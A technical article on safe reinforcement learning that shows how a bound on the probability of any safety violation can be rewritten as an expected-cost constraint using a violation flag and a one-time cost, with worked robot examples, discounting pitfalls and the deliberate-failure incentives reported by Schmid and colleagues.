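# Rewriting a bound on the probability of any violation as an expected-cost constraint

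## What it means to bound the probability of any violation

A joint chance constraint limits the probability that a system breaks a safety rule at least once during a task. For example, the designer of a delivery drone might accept a collision in at most one flight out of a hundred and ask for the fastest routes that respect this limit. These constraints date back to the 1950s in operations research, and they now appear in control engineering and in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from experience to collect reward. They are awkward to work with because most algorithms for safe reinforcement learning instead limit the average amount of some cost, which is not in general the same as limiting a probability. The two limits are equivalent if the model records whether the agent has already broken the rule and assigns a cost only to the first violation.

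### The model

Such a task is usually described as a Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step t, the system is in a state sₜ, such as the position and speed of a robot. The agent picks an action aₜ and receives a reward r(sₜ, aₜ). The system then moves at random to a next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action.

A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its actions. The rule may be random, so that at a fork the agent goes left with probability 0.3 and right with probability 0.7. An episode is one run from start to finish, and the horizon, T, is the number of steps in it. Because chance enters at every step, the same policy produces many different episodes. The usual aim is to maximise the expected total reward, which is the average over all of them.

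This model does not represent danger, but a designer can add it by specifying a safe set, the states the system is allowed to be in. A violation is a time step that the system spends outside the safe set, and the violation count N is the number of violations in an episode. N is random and lies between 0 and T.

Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, consider a chemical plant that may explode if temperature or pressure gets too high, and whose reward is its yield. A large negative reward for leaving the safe set will generally steer the agent away from explosions, but we cannot tell from the size of the penalty how probable an explosion remains. It also seems wrong to them to measure the yield and an explosion that may kill people on a single scale. They would rather state the tolerable probability directly and maximise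 the yield subject to it.

### A limit on the average and a limit on the probability

A constrained MDP (CMDP) adds a second signal to the reward, a cost c(sₜ, aₜ), and asks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy

E[Σₜ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d.

Here E is the expected value, the sum runs over the steps of an episode, and the designer sets the limit d. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use "CMDP" more broadly, for an MDP with any of seven kinds of safety constraint, but they count the expected-cost version among the most popular. They attribute its popularity to the expected cost having the same form as the expected reward. One can therefore add the two, with a weight on the cost, and use the sum in an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm.

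The joint chance constraint reads

Pr(sₜ is outside the safe set for at least one t) ≤ δ,

or, in terms of the violation count, Pr(N ≥ 1) ≤ δ. The number δ is the risk limit. Some authors state the same condition from the other side, as a probability of at least 1 − δ that the system stays in the safe set throughout.

To compare the two, let the cost be 1 for each step outside the safe set and 0 otherwise. The expected-cost constraint then becomes E[N] ≤ d. Take a horizon of 100 steps, a cost limit of d = 1, and two policies:

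- Under the first policy, the system spends exactly one step outside the safe set in every episode.
- Under the second, it spends 50 steps outside in 2% of episodes and none in the other 98%.

Both policies have E[N] = 1, so an expected-cost constraint on N allows either both or neither. But the probability of at least one violation is 1 under the first policy and 0.02 under the second, so only the second satisfies a risk limit of δ = 0.05.

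With 100 steps and a mean count of 1, the probability of a violation can take any value from 0.01 (one episode in a hundred lies wholly outside the safe set) to 1. Conversely, a violation probability of 0.02 is compatible with a mean count anywhere between 0.02 and 2, depending on how many steps each violating episode spends outside the safe set. A joint chance constraint treats an episode with one bad step and an episode with fifty as equally bad.

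Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023) make the same complaint about expected-cost limits in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*. Such a limit can accept violations in every trajectory as long as the total amount stays under the threshold, which they consider a poor fit for a self-driving car, where one collision is too many. They also object that the designer has to invent a cost signal and tune its threshold for each new problem, and still ends up with no guarantee about the probability of a violation. Discounting, which many formulations include, makes the threshold even harder to interpret. With a discount factor of 0.99, a violation at the last of 100 steps counts for only about 0.37 of one at the first, whereas the joint chance constraint treats a collision the same at any step.

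In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) list the expected-cost constraint and the bound on the probability of any violation as separate examples of a more general problem. They observe that a suitable cost can make the first constraint imply the second, but that the two are not equivalent. This is true for the costs they consider, which depend only on the current state, the action and the next state of the original model, and so cannot depend on whether a violation is the first or the fifth. An equivalent expected-cost constraint may still be possible if the designer enlarges the state.

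*Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2024) lists four safety requirements: the total cost never exceeds its limit, it stays within the limit on average, it exceeds the limit only with small probability, or its conditional value at risk (roughly, the average over the worst episodes) stays bounded. The third requirement, Pr(total cost > limit) ≤ α, becomes the joint chance constraint when each unsafe step has a cost of 1 and the limit is zero.

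### Joint and stage-wise limits

The word "joint" marks a contrast with a weaker requirement that looks very similar on paper. A stage-wise chance constraint limits the probability of a violation separately at each time step:

Pr(sₜ is outside the safe set) ≤ δ, for every t.

Any policy that meets the joint constraint also meets the stage-wise constraint, because a violation at a particular step is also a violation at some step. The converse is not true, because the probability of any violation also depends on how violations are correlated across steps. Suppose a policy has a 5% chance of being outside the safe set at each of ten steps. If the same 5% of episodes are responsible at every step, the probability of at least one violation is 0.05. If the ten events are independent, it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.40. If no episode ever contains more than one violation, it is 0.50. All three policies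 satisfy the stage-wise limit of 0.05, but only the first satisfies a joint limit of 0.05.

Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023) argue in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* that when a task has a finite horizon, a guarantee on the whole trajectory is generally more meaningful than separate guarantees at each time step. They also note that both kinds of constraint involve difficult probability calculations, but only the joint kind links the time steps. Whether a violation now affects the joint constraint depends on whether one has already happened, and the current state does not generally contain that information. Standard dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step and considers one state at a time, therefore does not apply directly.

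Over an infinite horizon, the joint constraint is usually impossible to satisfy. Suppose that, whatever the agent does, each step has at least a 0.1% chance of leaving the safe set. The probability of staying inside for n steps is then at most 0.999ⁿ, which is 37% for a thousand steps, less than 0.005% for ten thousand, and approaches zero as n grows. No policy can meet a limit of δ = 0.05, or any other limit below 1. Schmid and colleagues note that the probability of permanent safety is zero under mild assumptions, and that this is why stage-wise constraints are popular for infinite-horizon problems. They are common, for example, in model predictive control, where a controller repeatedly re-plans over a short window that moves forward in time.

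Exposure to risk that never stops rules out the joint constraint, so a task that ends by itself is an exception. Geibel and Wysotzki do not fix the number of steps in advance, but their episodes can end in harmless terminal states, such as a goal, after which the agent runs no further risk. Similarly, a robot that switches off in its dock can have a good chance of never violating a constraint.

### Where the idea comes from

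The practice of permitting violations up to a stated probability began in operations research. In *Chance-Constrained Programming* (1959), Charnes and Cooper looked for sequential decision rules for planning under uncertainty, rather than a single fixed plan. They proposed first finding the best probability distributions, then finding decision rules of a prescribed form that come as close to those distributions as possible. In *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints* (1963), they studied when such a problem can be replaced with a deterministic one. In their early formulation, each constraint had its own probability limit, much as each time step does in a stage-wise constraint.

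Miller and Wagner (1965), in *Chance Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints*, put the limit on the joint probability instead, which is the probability that several constraints all hold. For instance, a production plan may have to cover the demand for every one of its products; in an MDP, the constraint must hold at every time step. Most numerical methods of the day required concave constraint functions (a function is concave if its graph never falls below the straight line between any two of its points), so Miller and Wagner asked whether joint probabilities are concave. They found that with random right-hand sides, such as uncertain demand, joint probabilities are not concave for many distributions of practical importance. If the random quantities are independent, however, taking the logarithm of the joint probability gives a concave function in an important class of cases. This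 works because the probability that several independent events all happen is a product, the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a sum of concave functions is concave. Jagannathan and Rao (1973), in *A Class of Nonlinear Chance-Constrained Programming Models with Joint Constraints*, point out the independence assumption before they extend the result to nonlinear models. For linear constraints with normally distributed coefficients, Miller and Wagner found the joint constraint nonconcave.

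Independence is a lot to ask. Demand in neighbouring towns rises and falls together, and the position of a robot at one step largely determines its position at the next. The Hungarian mathematician András Prékopa brought dependent variables into the theory in 1971 with the notion of a logarithmically concave measure. This is a probability distribution for which

Pr(wA + (1 − w)B) ≥ Pr(A)ʷ · Pr(B)¹⁻ʷ

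for all convex sets A and B and every weight w between 0 and 1, where wA + (1 − w)B contains all the weighted averages of a point of A and a point of B. Multivariate normal distributions qualify, whatever their correlations. Prékopa used the property to prove convexity for a wide class of problems with joint constraints. His theorems concern decisions that consist of a vector of numbers, though, and the question takes a different form when the decision is a policy.

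Reinforcement learning researchers took up the subject in the 2000s. Earlier, in 1998, Fulkerson, Littman and Keim had sketched a way for automated planners to look for the lowest-cost plan whose probability of reaching the goal is high enough. Geibel defined risk in 2001 as the probability of entering an error state, and he and Wysotzki then searched for high-reward policies whose risk stays below a user-chosen threshold. Most work on risk at the time dealt with the variance of the total reward or with its worst outcomes, but Geibel and Wysotzki found neither suitable. In a small grid world they used, a policy that headed for the error states as fast as possible had no higher variance than one that headed for the goal as fast as possible.

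Geibel and Wysotzki took their larger test problem from chance-constrained programming. A tank with random inflows feeds a distillation column. The controller should hold the outflow near a target while keeping the probability that the tank level or the concentrations leave their set intervals within an allowed limit. Li, Wendt and colleagues had solved this problem in 2002 for linear dynamics and Gaussian inflows. Geibel and Wysotzki's learning algorithm required neither assumption, but it had no guarantee of convergence. So that reinforcement learning methods could handle risk, they wrote it as the expected total of a cost that an episode incurs at most once.

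The joint constraint is still less commonly used. Wachi and colleagues describe it as quite challenging to solve directly, and report that most earlier work relies on approximations or special assumptions about the system.

### A robot with two routes

A small example shows the differences between these constraints. A robot has ten time steps, t = 0 to 9, to make a delivery, and it chooses its route once, at the start. The long route has a reward of 4 and is always safe. The short route has a reward of 10, but with probability 0.10 the robot slips into a forbidden zone at t = 3 and stays there for five steps, through t = 7. It then leaves the zone and completes the delivery, so the reward is 10 whether or not it slips.

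| Route and outcome | Probability, given the route | Total reward | Violation count N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Short, no slip | 0.90 | 10 | 0 |
| Short, slip at t = 3 | 0.10 | 10 | 5 |

The safe set consists of every position outside the forbidden zone. The robot makes only one decision, so its whole policy can be described by q, the probability of choosing the short route. At q = 0 it always takes the long route, at q = 1 it always takes the short route, and at values in between it chooses at random before setting off. The risk limit is δ = 0.05, so at most one delivery in twenty may involve any time in the forbidden zone. The designer must find the q with the highest expected reward for which Pr(N ≥ 1) ≤ 0.05.

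## Writing the constraint: the flag, the one-time cost and the equality

An algorithm for constrained MDPs needs a cost for each time step and a limit on the expected total. To apply one to the robot's constraint, Pr(N ≥ 1) ≤ 0.05, the designer needs a cost whose expected total equals the probability of a violation. The designer first decides what the limit covers, then adds a violation flag to the state, assigns a cost of 1 to the first violation and 0 to later ones, and sets the cost limit to δ. A policy satisfies the new constraint if and only if it satisfies the old one.

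### What the limit covers

To interpret a probability of violation, we need to know which states count as violations and over what period. Here an episode has steps t = 0 to T − 1, and starting outside the safe set counts as a violation at t = 0. If the state after the last action also matters, the designer should extend the horizon by one step.

The limit δ applies to a single episode, but most systems run many. If each episode independently has a violation probability of 0.001, the probability of at least one violation in 1,000 episodes is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Keeping that probability at 5% would require a limit of about 0.00005 per episode.

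The episodes may well not be independent. If a worn sensor causes most of the violations, they will cluster in the episodes after it wears out, and a deployment with no violations will be more likely than the formula suggests. Without any assumption about dependence, a risk of 0.001 per episode is compatible with anything from a 0.1% to a 100% chance of at least one violation over 1,000 episodes. A designer who cares about the whole deployment can treat it as one long episode and carry the flag over from each run to the next.

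The limit can also apply to each starting state separately or to the average over starting states. Geibel and Wysotzki require the risk to stay below the limit from every starting state of interest. Limiting the average is a weaker requirement. For example, a policy with no risk from nine starts and a risk of 0.5 from the tenth has an average risk of 0.05 if all ten are equally likely. In their grid world of 36 squares, 11 squares were error states and the risk limit was 0.13. The policy with the highest value exceeded this limit from two of the other 25 squares. The policy with the lowest risk met it from all 25, but its mean value was 0.442 instead of 0.46. With separate limits, if the agent must use one fixed, non-random policy, there may be none that is best from every start.

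### Adding the flag

At t = 8, a robot that slipped on the short route is back outside the forbidden zone, and its position may not reveal that it was ever inside. The designer therefore adds a variable fₜ to the state. It starts at f₀ = 0 and follows the rule

fₜ₊₁ = 1 if fₜ = 1 or sₜ is outside the safe set, and fₜ₊₁ = 0 otherwise.

The flag fₜ is 1 exactly when a violation has occurred before step t. The new state is the pair (sₜ, fₜ). The next flag depends only on the current pair, so the model is still an MDP, with at most twice as many states as the original. The flag does not affect the original system's transitions.

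With this timing, the flag is still 0 during the first violating step and becomes 1 right after it. The first violation is therefore the only step at which the state is outside the safe set and the flag is 0.

If a violation ends the task anyway, as an explosion in a chemical plant would, the designer can replace the flag with an absorbing state. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, assume that an agent that enters the unsafe set stays there and collects no more reward. They split the set into an entry state, which the agent occupies for one step, and a state in which it then remains, so that they can attach the cost to the entry state alone. Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, also use an absorbing unsafe state, and note that a binary variable can serve the same purpose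 when the system can leave the unsafe set. The delivery robot needs the flag, because an absorbing state would stop it from completing the delivery after a slip.

### Charging the first violation

The cost is

c(sₜ, fₜ) = 1 if sₜ is outside the safe set and fₜ = 0, and c(sₜ, fₜ) = 0 otherwise.

For a delivery in which the robot slips, the steps look like this:

| Step t | Position | Flag fₜ | Cost |
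|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | Safe | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Forbidden zone | 0 | 1 |
| 4 to 7 | Forbidden zone | 1 | 0 |
| 8 to 9 | Safe | 1 | 0 |

The violation count N is 5, but the total cost is 1. Let C be the total cost of an episode, C = Σₜ c(sₜ, fₜ). The proof that its expectation equals the probability of a violation is short:

1. If the episode contains no violation, every sₜ is in the safe set, so every cost is 0 and C = 0.
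2. If it contains at least one violation, let τ be the step of the first. Before τ, the system is in the safe set and the cost is 0.
3. At τ, the system is outside the safe set and f_τ = 0, since no earlier step was a violation. The cost is 1.
4. After τ, the flag is 1, so the cost is 0 wherever the system goes. Hence C = 1.
5. C is therefore 1 when N ≥ 1 and 0 when N = 0, which gives E[C] = 1 · Pr(N ≥ 1) + 0 · Pr(N = 0) = Pr(N ≥ 1).

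With the cost limit set to δ, the constraint E[C] ≤ δ is equivalent to Pr(N ≥ 1) ≤ δ. This holds for every policy, including one that acts at random or uses the entire history, and it doesn't require independence between time steps or any particular form of the transition probabilities.

The two-route problem is now easy to solve. The robot takes the short route with probability q and slips on it with probability 0.10, so E[C] = 0.10q. The constraint 0.10q ≤ 0.05 gives q ≤ 0.5. The expected reward is

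4(1 − q) + 10q = 4 + 6q,

which increases with q, so the best choice is q = 0.5, with an expected reward of 7. The robot takes each route half the time, and 5% of all deliveries include a slip. A cost on every violating step would count each slip five times and force a lower q.

### Other ways to write the same probability

Any probability is the expectation of an indicator, a variable that equals 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Mestres and colleagues use this fact to write the joint constraint as an expectation without a flag. They define one function of the complete trajectory, equal to 1 − δ minus an indicator that the system stayed safe throughout, and require its expectation to be at most zero. They can estimate the gradient of this expectation from sampled episodes. Adding the flag makes it possible to split the indicator into costs for single steps, each of which depends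 only on the current augmented state, as dynamic programming requires.

The indicator is often written as a product. Let Iₜ be 1 if sₜ is in the safe set and 0 otherwise. The product I₀ · I₁ · … · I_{T−1} is 1 if every state is safe and 0 otherwise, so its expectation is the probability of staying safe. Schmid and colleagues start from this product in their 2023 paper and make it usable in dynamic programming by adding a binary state b, which starts at I₀ and is multiplied by the new indicator at each step. The final value of b equals the whole product. Their variable is the reverse of the flag used here, since it is 1 while the trajectory is safe and drops to 0 at the first violation. The constraint becomes E[final b] ≥ 1 − δ, which needs a cost or reward only at the last step. If the unsafe state is absorbing, the product reduces to the last indicator, because a system that is safe at the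 end must have been safe throughout.

An infinite horizon has no last step at which to read the flag. Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026), in *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, therefore add a second binary variable, ψₜ, which is 1 only at the step of the first violation. E[ψₜ] is the probability that the first violation falls at t. An episode cannot have two first violations, so these events are mutually exclusive and their probabilities add up:

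Σₜ E[ψₜ] = Σₜ Pr(first violation at t) = Pr(at least one violation).

ψₜ is the one-time cost under another name. In the robot's case, only the term for t = 3 differs from zero, and it equals 0.10q.

An infinite-horizon joint constraint is possible only if the probability of a first violation at step t falls towards zero quickly enough for the sum over all steps to stay below δ. This cannot happen if each step carries some minimum risk, but Cordiano and colleagues show that it can happen for a system that settles down, even if the disturbances have no upper bound. Suppose a controller keeps the expected squared distance from a target at step t to at most ρᵗ times the squared starting distance, with ρ < 1. Let the system start at distance 1 and let every unsafe state lie at distance 20 or more. By Markov's inequality, the probability of being unsafe at step t is at most ρᵗ/400. With ρ = 0.9,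 these bounds sum to 1/(400 × 0.1) = 0.025, so a limit of 0.05 holds for all time. The disturbances do have to fade as the system approaches the target or as time passes.

### The construction by Geibel and Wysotzki

Geibel and Wysotzki proved the equality for episodes that end on reaching an error state. They add an absorbing state η, which the agent enters after reaching either an error state or a harmless terminal state. The move from an error state to η has a cost of 1, and every other move has a cost of 0. Their Proposition 4.1 states that the risk, meaning the probability of reaching an error state, equals the expected undiscounted sum of these costs. The proof uses the observation above that the sum is always 0 or 1.

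The cost applies when the agent leaves an error state, not when it enters one, so that episodes that start in an error state are counted correctly. Such an episode has a risk of 1 by definition, but the agent never enters the error state, so a cost on entry would total 0. The agent does move from the error state to η, so a cost on leaving totals 1. The cost c(sₜ, fₜ) also counts the starting state, because it depends on the state and flag at step t, including t = 0. A programmer who attaches the cost to the next state, as many simulators do with rewards, has to check the starting state separately.

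### What discounting does to the equality

The proof gives every step the same weight. If the algorithm multiplies the cost at step t by γᵗ, with a discount factor γ below 1, an episode with its first violation at step τ has a total cost of γ^τ and not 1. The constraint then reads

E[γ^τ] ≤ δ,

where γ^τ counts as 0 for an episode without a violation. Since γ^τ is never more than 1, the left-hand side is never more than the true probability of a violation, as Geibel and Wysotzki note for their own discounted risk. The error is therefore in the dangerous direction, and it grows with the time of the first violation.

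If the robot's cost is discounted with γ = 0.9, the slip at t = 3 has weight 0.9³ = 0.729 and the constraint becomes 0.0729q ≤ 0.05. This permits q up to about 0.686, which gives a true violation probability of about 0.069. If the slip came at t = 9, its weight would be only 0.387, and the robot could take the short route every time, with a violation probability of 0.10. The problem gets much worse in longer tasks. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, a policy that is certain to commit its first violation at step 300 satisfies the discounted constraint, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.049.

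Wagener and colleagues explain that the discounted constraint bounds the probability of a violation in a task of random length. If the task continues with probability γ after each step and otherwise stops, whatever the agent does, then its last step, H, follows a geometric distribution, Pr(H = h) = (1 − γ)γʰ. A first violation at step τ counts only if the task reaches that step, which has probability γ^τ, so the discounted cost is the probability of a violation from step 0 through step H. The main text of their paper ends the interval one step earlier, but the proof in the appendix includes step H, and the equality holds only if that step is included. The mean of H is γ/(1 − γ), which is 9 for γ = 0.9 and 99 for γ = 0.99.

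The same constraint also bounds a weighted average, over all horizons, of the probability of staying safe up to that horizon. A high probability over short horizons can therefore offset a zero probability over long ones, as with the certain violation at step 300. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that separate limits at every horizon imply a limit on the average.

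A random stopping time is a fair description of some tasks, such as a patrol that the operator may call off with the same small probability at each step. But *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) warns that a constant γ may be inaccurate when termination depends on the state or the action. For example, a delivery ends when the robot arrives, which depends on both its state and its actions.

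Discounting is used in safety problems because it has technical advantages. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) introduces it because the undiscounted recursion in its problem is not guaranteed to be a contraction, an update that brings any two estimates closer together each time and so leads to a single answer. Geibel and Wysotzki faced a related problem, since their algorithm could oscillate when it discounted the reward but not the risk. They suggest learning with the discounted risk and using the true risk to decide whether the policy meets the limit, which requires two risk estimates for each state. In their grid world, this produced the same policy as learning with the true risk, but that is one small example, and the oscillations had not caused much trouble there.

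The direct solution is to discount the reward but not the cost. Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki do this in *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, arguing that a safety probability cannot be calculated with discounting as other rewards can. Cordiano and colleagues also do this. A late reward then counts for little while a late violation still counts in full, so the best trade-off changes over time. To let the policy account for this, Cordiano and colleagues add the current discount weight γᵗ to the state. In a finite-horizon problem, including the time step in the state serves the same purpose.

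If an algorithm only accepts discounted costs, a designer can still guarantee the bound over a finite horizon by lowering the limit. Every possible first violation has a weight of at least γᵀ⁻¹, so a discounted cost of at most δγᵀ⁻¹ implies a true probability of a violation of at most δ. For the robot with γ = 0.9, the limit drops from 0.05 to about 0.019. This permits q of about 0.27 and an expected reward of 5.6, compared with 7 under the exact constraint. Over 1,000 steps with γ = 0.99, the limit would shrink by a factor of more than 20,000.

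### Several rules, and rules about reaching a goal

A drone may have to avoid collisions and stay out of a quiet zone. If one shared flag switches on when the drone breaks either rule, the constraint limits the probability of breaking at least one of them. This works if the two violations are about equally serious. If collisions are much worse, a shared limit of 0.05 is a poor choice because it would allow a 5% probability of collision. With a separate flag and one-time cost for each rule, the designer can allow a probability of 0.001 for a collision and 0.05 for entering the quiet zone. However, ten separate flags can multiply the number of states by 1,024, while a shared flag at most doubles it.

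*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) uses separate limits in a more general setting. Each constraint has its own cost, budget for the discounted total of that cost, and permitted probability of exceeding the budget. Because a violation now depends on the total cost, the designer can replace the flag with a running total and charge 1 when it first exceeds the budget. As long as the underlying costs are never negative, the total cannot fall back below the budget, and the same proof applies.

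Some tasks also require the agent to reach a target. A reach-avoid rule asks the system to get to a target set and to stay in the safe set until it does. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming*, handle this with a variable that takes three values:

- 1 means that the system has stayed safe but has not yet reached the target.
- 2 means that it reached the target safely. The variable then keeps this value, even if the system later leaves the safe set.
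- 0 means that it left the safe set before reaching the target. This value is permanent too.

The episode is a success if the final value is 2. A robot that wanders safely until time runs out ends with a 1 and has failed. If the designer assigns a cost of 1 at the end of every episode whose final value is not 2, the expected cost equals the probability of failure.

Discounting the probability of success has the opposite effect. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a value in which the only reward comes at the first safe arrival and is discounted by the arrival time. This value is at most the true probability of success, so a policy for which it is at least 1 − δ meets the limit. But the requirement can be far too strict. With a discount factor of 0.99, a policy that is certain to arrive safely at step 6 has a value of only 0.941 and fails a requirement of 0.95.

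More complicated rules need more memory. Suppose a hospital robot must not enter a ward before it has collected the medicine. Its designer can add a variable with the values "no medicine yet", "medicine collected" and "rule broken". The variable changes from the first value to the second at the pharmacy, and to "rule broken" if the robot enters the ward too early. It never leaves "rule broken", so a cost of 1 on entry is incurred at most once, and its expected total equals the probability of breaking the rule. A finite set of memory values with fixed rules for moving between them is a finite automaton. Researchers use automata in the same way for rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "never A until B". Schmid and colleagues describe their binary state as a simple case of this technique. The number of states grows in proportion to the size of the automaton, so in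 this example it at most triples.

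## What the agent does once a violation has happened

The one-time cost is 0 at every step after the first violation, so the constraint gives the agent no reason to avoid a second. From then on, the agent collects as much reward as it can. An agent allowed to fail in 5% of its episodes also has a motive to fail on purpose in some of them if unsafe episodes save effort or bring in more reward. Both behaviours are compatible with Pr(N ≥ 1) ≤ δ, so a designer who doesn't want them has to change the objective, the cost or what happens after a violation.

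### A two-stage example

Suppose an episode has two stages. In the first, a violation occurs with probability 0.04, whatever the agent does. In the second, the agent chooses between a careful action, which gives a reward of 4 and carries no risk, and a risky action, which gives a reward of 10 and causes a violation with probability 0.10. The agent receives the reward even if a violation follows. The risk limit is δ = 0.05.

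The unavoidable violations take up 0.04 of the limit and leave 0.01. An agent that can see the flag treats two cases differently:

- After a first-stage violation (4% of episodes), the risky action adds nothing to the expected cost, because the episode has already incurred its cost of 1. The agent always takes the risky action and receives 10.
- After a clean first stage (96% of episodes), the agent takes the risky action with probability p. This adds 0.96 × 0.10 × p = 0.096p to the probability of a violation. Setting 0.096p = 0.01 gives p ≈ 0.104 and an average reward of 4 + 6p = 4.625.

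The expected reward is 0.04 × 10 + 0.96 × 4.625 = 4.84.

An agent that cannot observe the flag has to use the same p in both cases. The constraint still permits p ≈ 0.104, because a risky action can cause a first violation only if the first stage had no violation. The expected reward is therefore 4.625.

After a first stage without a violation, the two agents behave identically. The agent that sees the flag gets its whole gain of 0.215 from acting recklessly in the 4% of episodes that already contain a violation: 0.04 × (10 − 4.625) = 0.215. As a result, 0.4% of its episodes contain two violations, compared with about 0.04% for the agent that cannot see the flag. Both policies still meet the limit, with a violation probability of 0.05.

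### Optimal but "controversial" policies

Once a violation has occurred, the optimal policy that Schmid and colleagues describe (2023; journal version 2025) is the lowest-cost policy for the same task without any safety rule.

In one simulation, a vehicle moves at constant speed under random disturbances, and its cost grows with its distance from a central point. The optimal policy and a policy from an older method, which penalizes every step in the restricted area, both stayed safe with probability 0.9. When the vehicle did enter the restricted area, it drove on through under the optimal policy but left as fast as possible under the older method. The optimal policy had an average cost of 7,260, compared with 7,580 for the older method.

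A charge for every unsafe step can also produce strange behaviour. In another example, a fishery tries to maximise its catch over 100 time steps while keeping the fish stock above a critical level throughout with probability at least 0.75. Below that level, the stock has almost no chance of recovering, even if all fishing stops. With the one-time charge, the fishery responds to a high risk of collapse by catching whatever is left. With the repeated charge, it protects the stock until near the end, then deliberately crashes it because few steps remain to be charged. The one-time charge gives the larger catch, 130.13 units compared with 121.69.

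Schmid and colleagues conclude that optimal policies for the joint constraint can be "controversial" in many applications. If all the safe actions have high costs, the optimal policy may choose actions that are likely to cause a violation. They point out that a partly trained agent may also break rules for a short-term gain, but further training removes that problem, whereas here even the fully optimal policy may violate the constraint intentionally. In their 2024 paper, they call this behaviour "hedonistic". They consider the standard problem suitable for tasks that restart from the same state, repeat indefinitely, and have a constraint that no longer matters once the system has violated it.

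### A robot that gives up

The 2026 paper by Schmid and colleagues gives an extreme example of deliberate failure. A simulated robot moves through a 10-by-10 area with obstacles. At each of 15 time steps it chooses a speed and a heading, and noise disturbs its steering and position. Its cost is the sum of its chosen speeds, a stand-in for energy use. It must reach a target without entering an obstacle in at least 60% of runs, so δ = 0.4. Arriving too late counts as a failure, just like a collision.

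They computed the policies by dynamic programming and simulated each one 1,000 times in four environments. The table gives the average costs for the standard problem, which minimises the cost of all runs, and for their alternative, which they call safe-optimal.

| Environment | Standard, all runs | Standard, failed | Standard, successful | Safe-optimal, all runs | Safe-optimal, failed | Safe-optimal, successful |
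|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 9.84 | 0.96 | 16.38 | 12.53 | 6.85 | 16.23 |
| Simple-Slit | 9.46 | 0.68 | 16.23 | 11.39 | 6.75 | 14.31 |
| Zigzag | 8.47 | 0.72 | 13.30 | 10.16 | 6.83 | 12.63 |
| Balls | 5.85 | 0.73 | 9.21 | 5.93 | 4.10 | 7.04 |

In the Simple environment, failed runs under the standard policy had an average cost of only 0.96, compared with 16.38 for successful runs. The robot is allowed to fail in 40% of runs, and the lowest-cost way to fail is to stay near the start and save energy. Most failures are of this kind rather than accidents on the way to the target. In the other runs, the robot takes a long, cautious route because these failures have already used up its allowance.

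The permitted risk therefore does not lower the cost of successful deliveries. When Schmid and colleagues varied the required probability of success in an environment with a slit through the obstacle, the average cost of a successful run under the standard policy stayed the same. Only the number of runs in which the robot stayed at the start changed.

A failure allowance of 40% makes the effect unusually easy to see. With δ = 0.05, the robot could give up in at most 5% of runs, but it would have the same incentive to do so.

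### Optimising only the successful runs

The remedy in the 2026 paper is to ignore the cost of failed runs. Let L be the total cost of a run, and let S be 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails. Each run also has a weight a between 0 and 1, which the optimiser chooses together with the policy. The safe-optimal problem is to

minimise E[a · L] subject to E[a · S] ≥ 1 − δ.

If the weight a is 1 for every run, this is the standard problem. In general, a is at most 1, so the constraint still guarantees a success probability of at least 1 − δ. A failed run contributes nothing to the constraint, whatever its weight, so the optimiser can set its weight to 0, and a low-cost failure then no longer lowers the average cost.

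If the weight were fixed at 1 for successful runs and 0 for failed ones, the agent could reduce the objective by deliberately failing any run whose cost was getting high, because the cost of a failed run would not count. If the optimiser can choose the weights, it can drop a high-cost run without making it fail.

The best weights follow from a Lagrange multiplier λ, which makes the constraint part of the objective. Counting a successful run adds L − λ to the objective, so the run should be counted if L is less than λ. Counting a failed run adds the full L.

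The weight depends only on whether the run succeeded and how much it cost. The absorbing unsafe state, or the flag, already records a failure, so Schmid and colleagues need only two more additions to the model:

1. A running-cost state starts at 0 and increases by the cost of each step.
2. After the last step, the agent makes one more decision, whether to count the run.

The objective and the constraint are now expectations of quantities available at the end of the run, so the problem is a CMDP. The drawback is that the state space is large. In the experiments, 2,500 positions and 225 levels of running cost gave 562,500 combinations.

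The safe-optimal policies reduced the average cost of successful runs in all four environments. In Simple-Slit, where a narrow gap is a risky shortcut, it fell from 16.23 to 14.31. In Balls it fell by almost a quarter, but in Simple by only 1%. Failed runs cost more because most of them were now real attempts, and the average cost over all runs rose in all four environments. A designer who pays for the energy used in failed runs may therefore prefer the standard policy.

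The comparison is inexact because the averages imply that these policies' success rates ranged from about 56% to 62%. The small difference in Simple may mean little. A policy that Schmid and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning on the safe-optimal problem missed the shortcut in Simple-Slit, and its successful runs had a cost of 16.30.

With the new objective, accepting more risk does lower the cost of successful runs. In the environment with a slit, the policy for λ = 20 succeeded in 96% of runs at an average cost of 16.99 per success. The policy for λ = 14 used the slit and succeeded in 46% of runs at an average of 12.41.

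The formulation is ambiguous because equally good solutions can have different success probabilities. Schmid and colleagues give an example with a single decision. Doing nothing costs 0 and always fails, while acting costs 1 and succeeds half the time. The required success probability is 0.25, so the standard solution is to act half the time, which gives exactly 25% success. In the safe-optimal problem, the agent can act half the time and count every success, or act every time and count each success with weight ½. Both have an objective value of 0.25, but the first succeeds 25% of the time and the second 50%.

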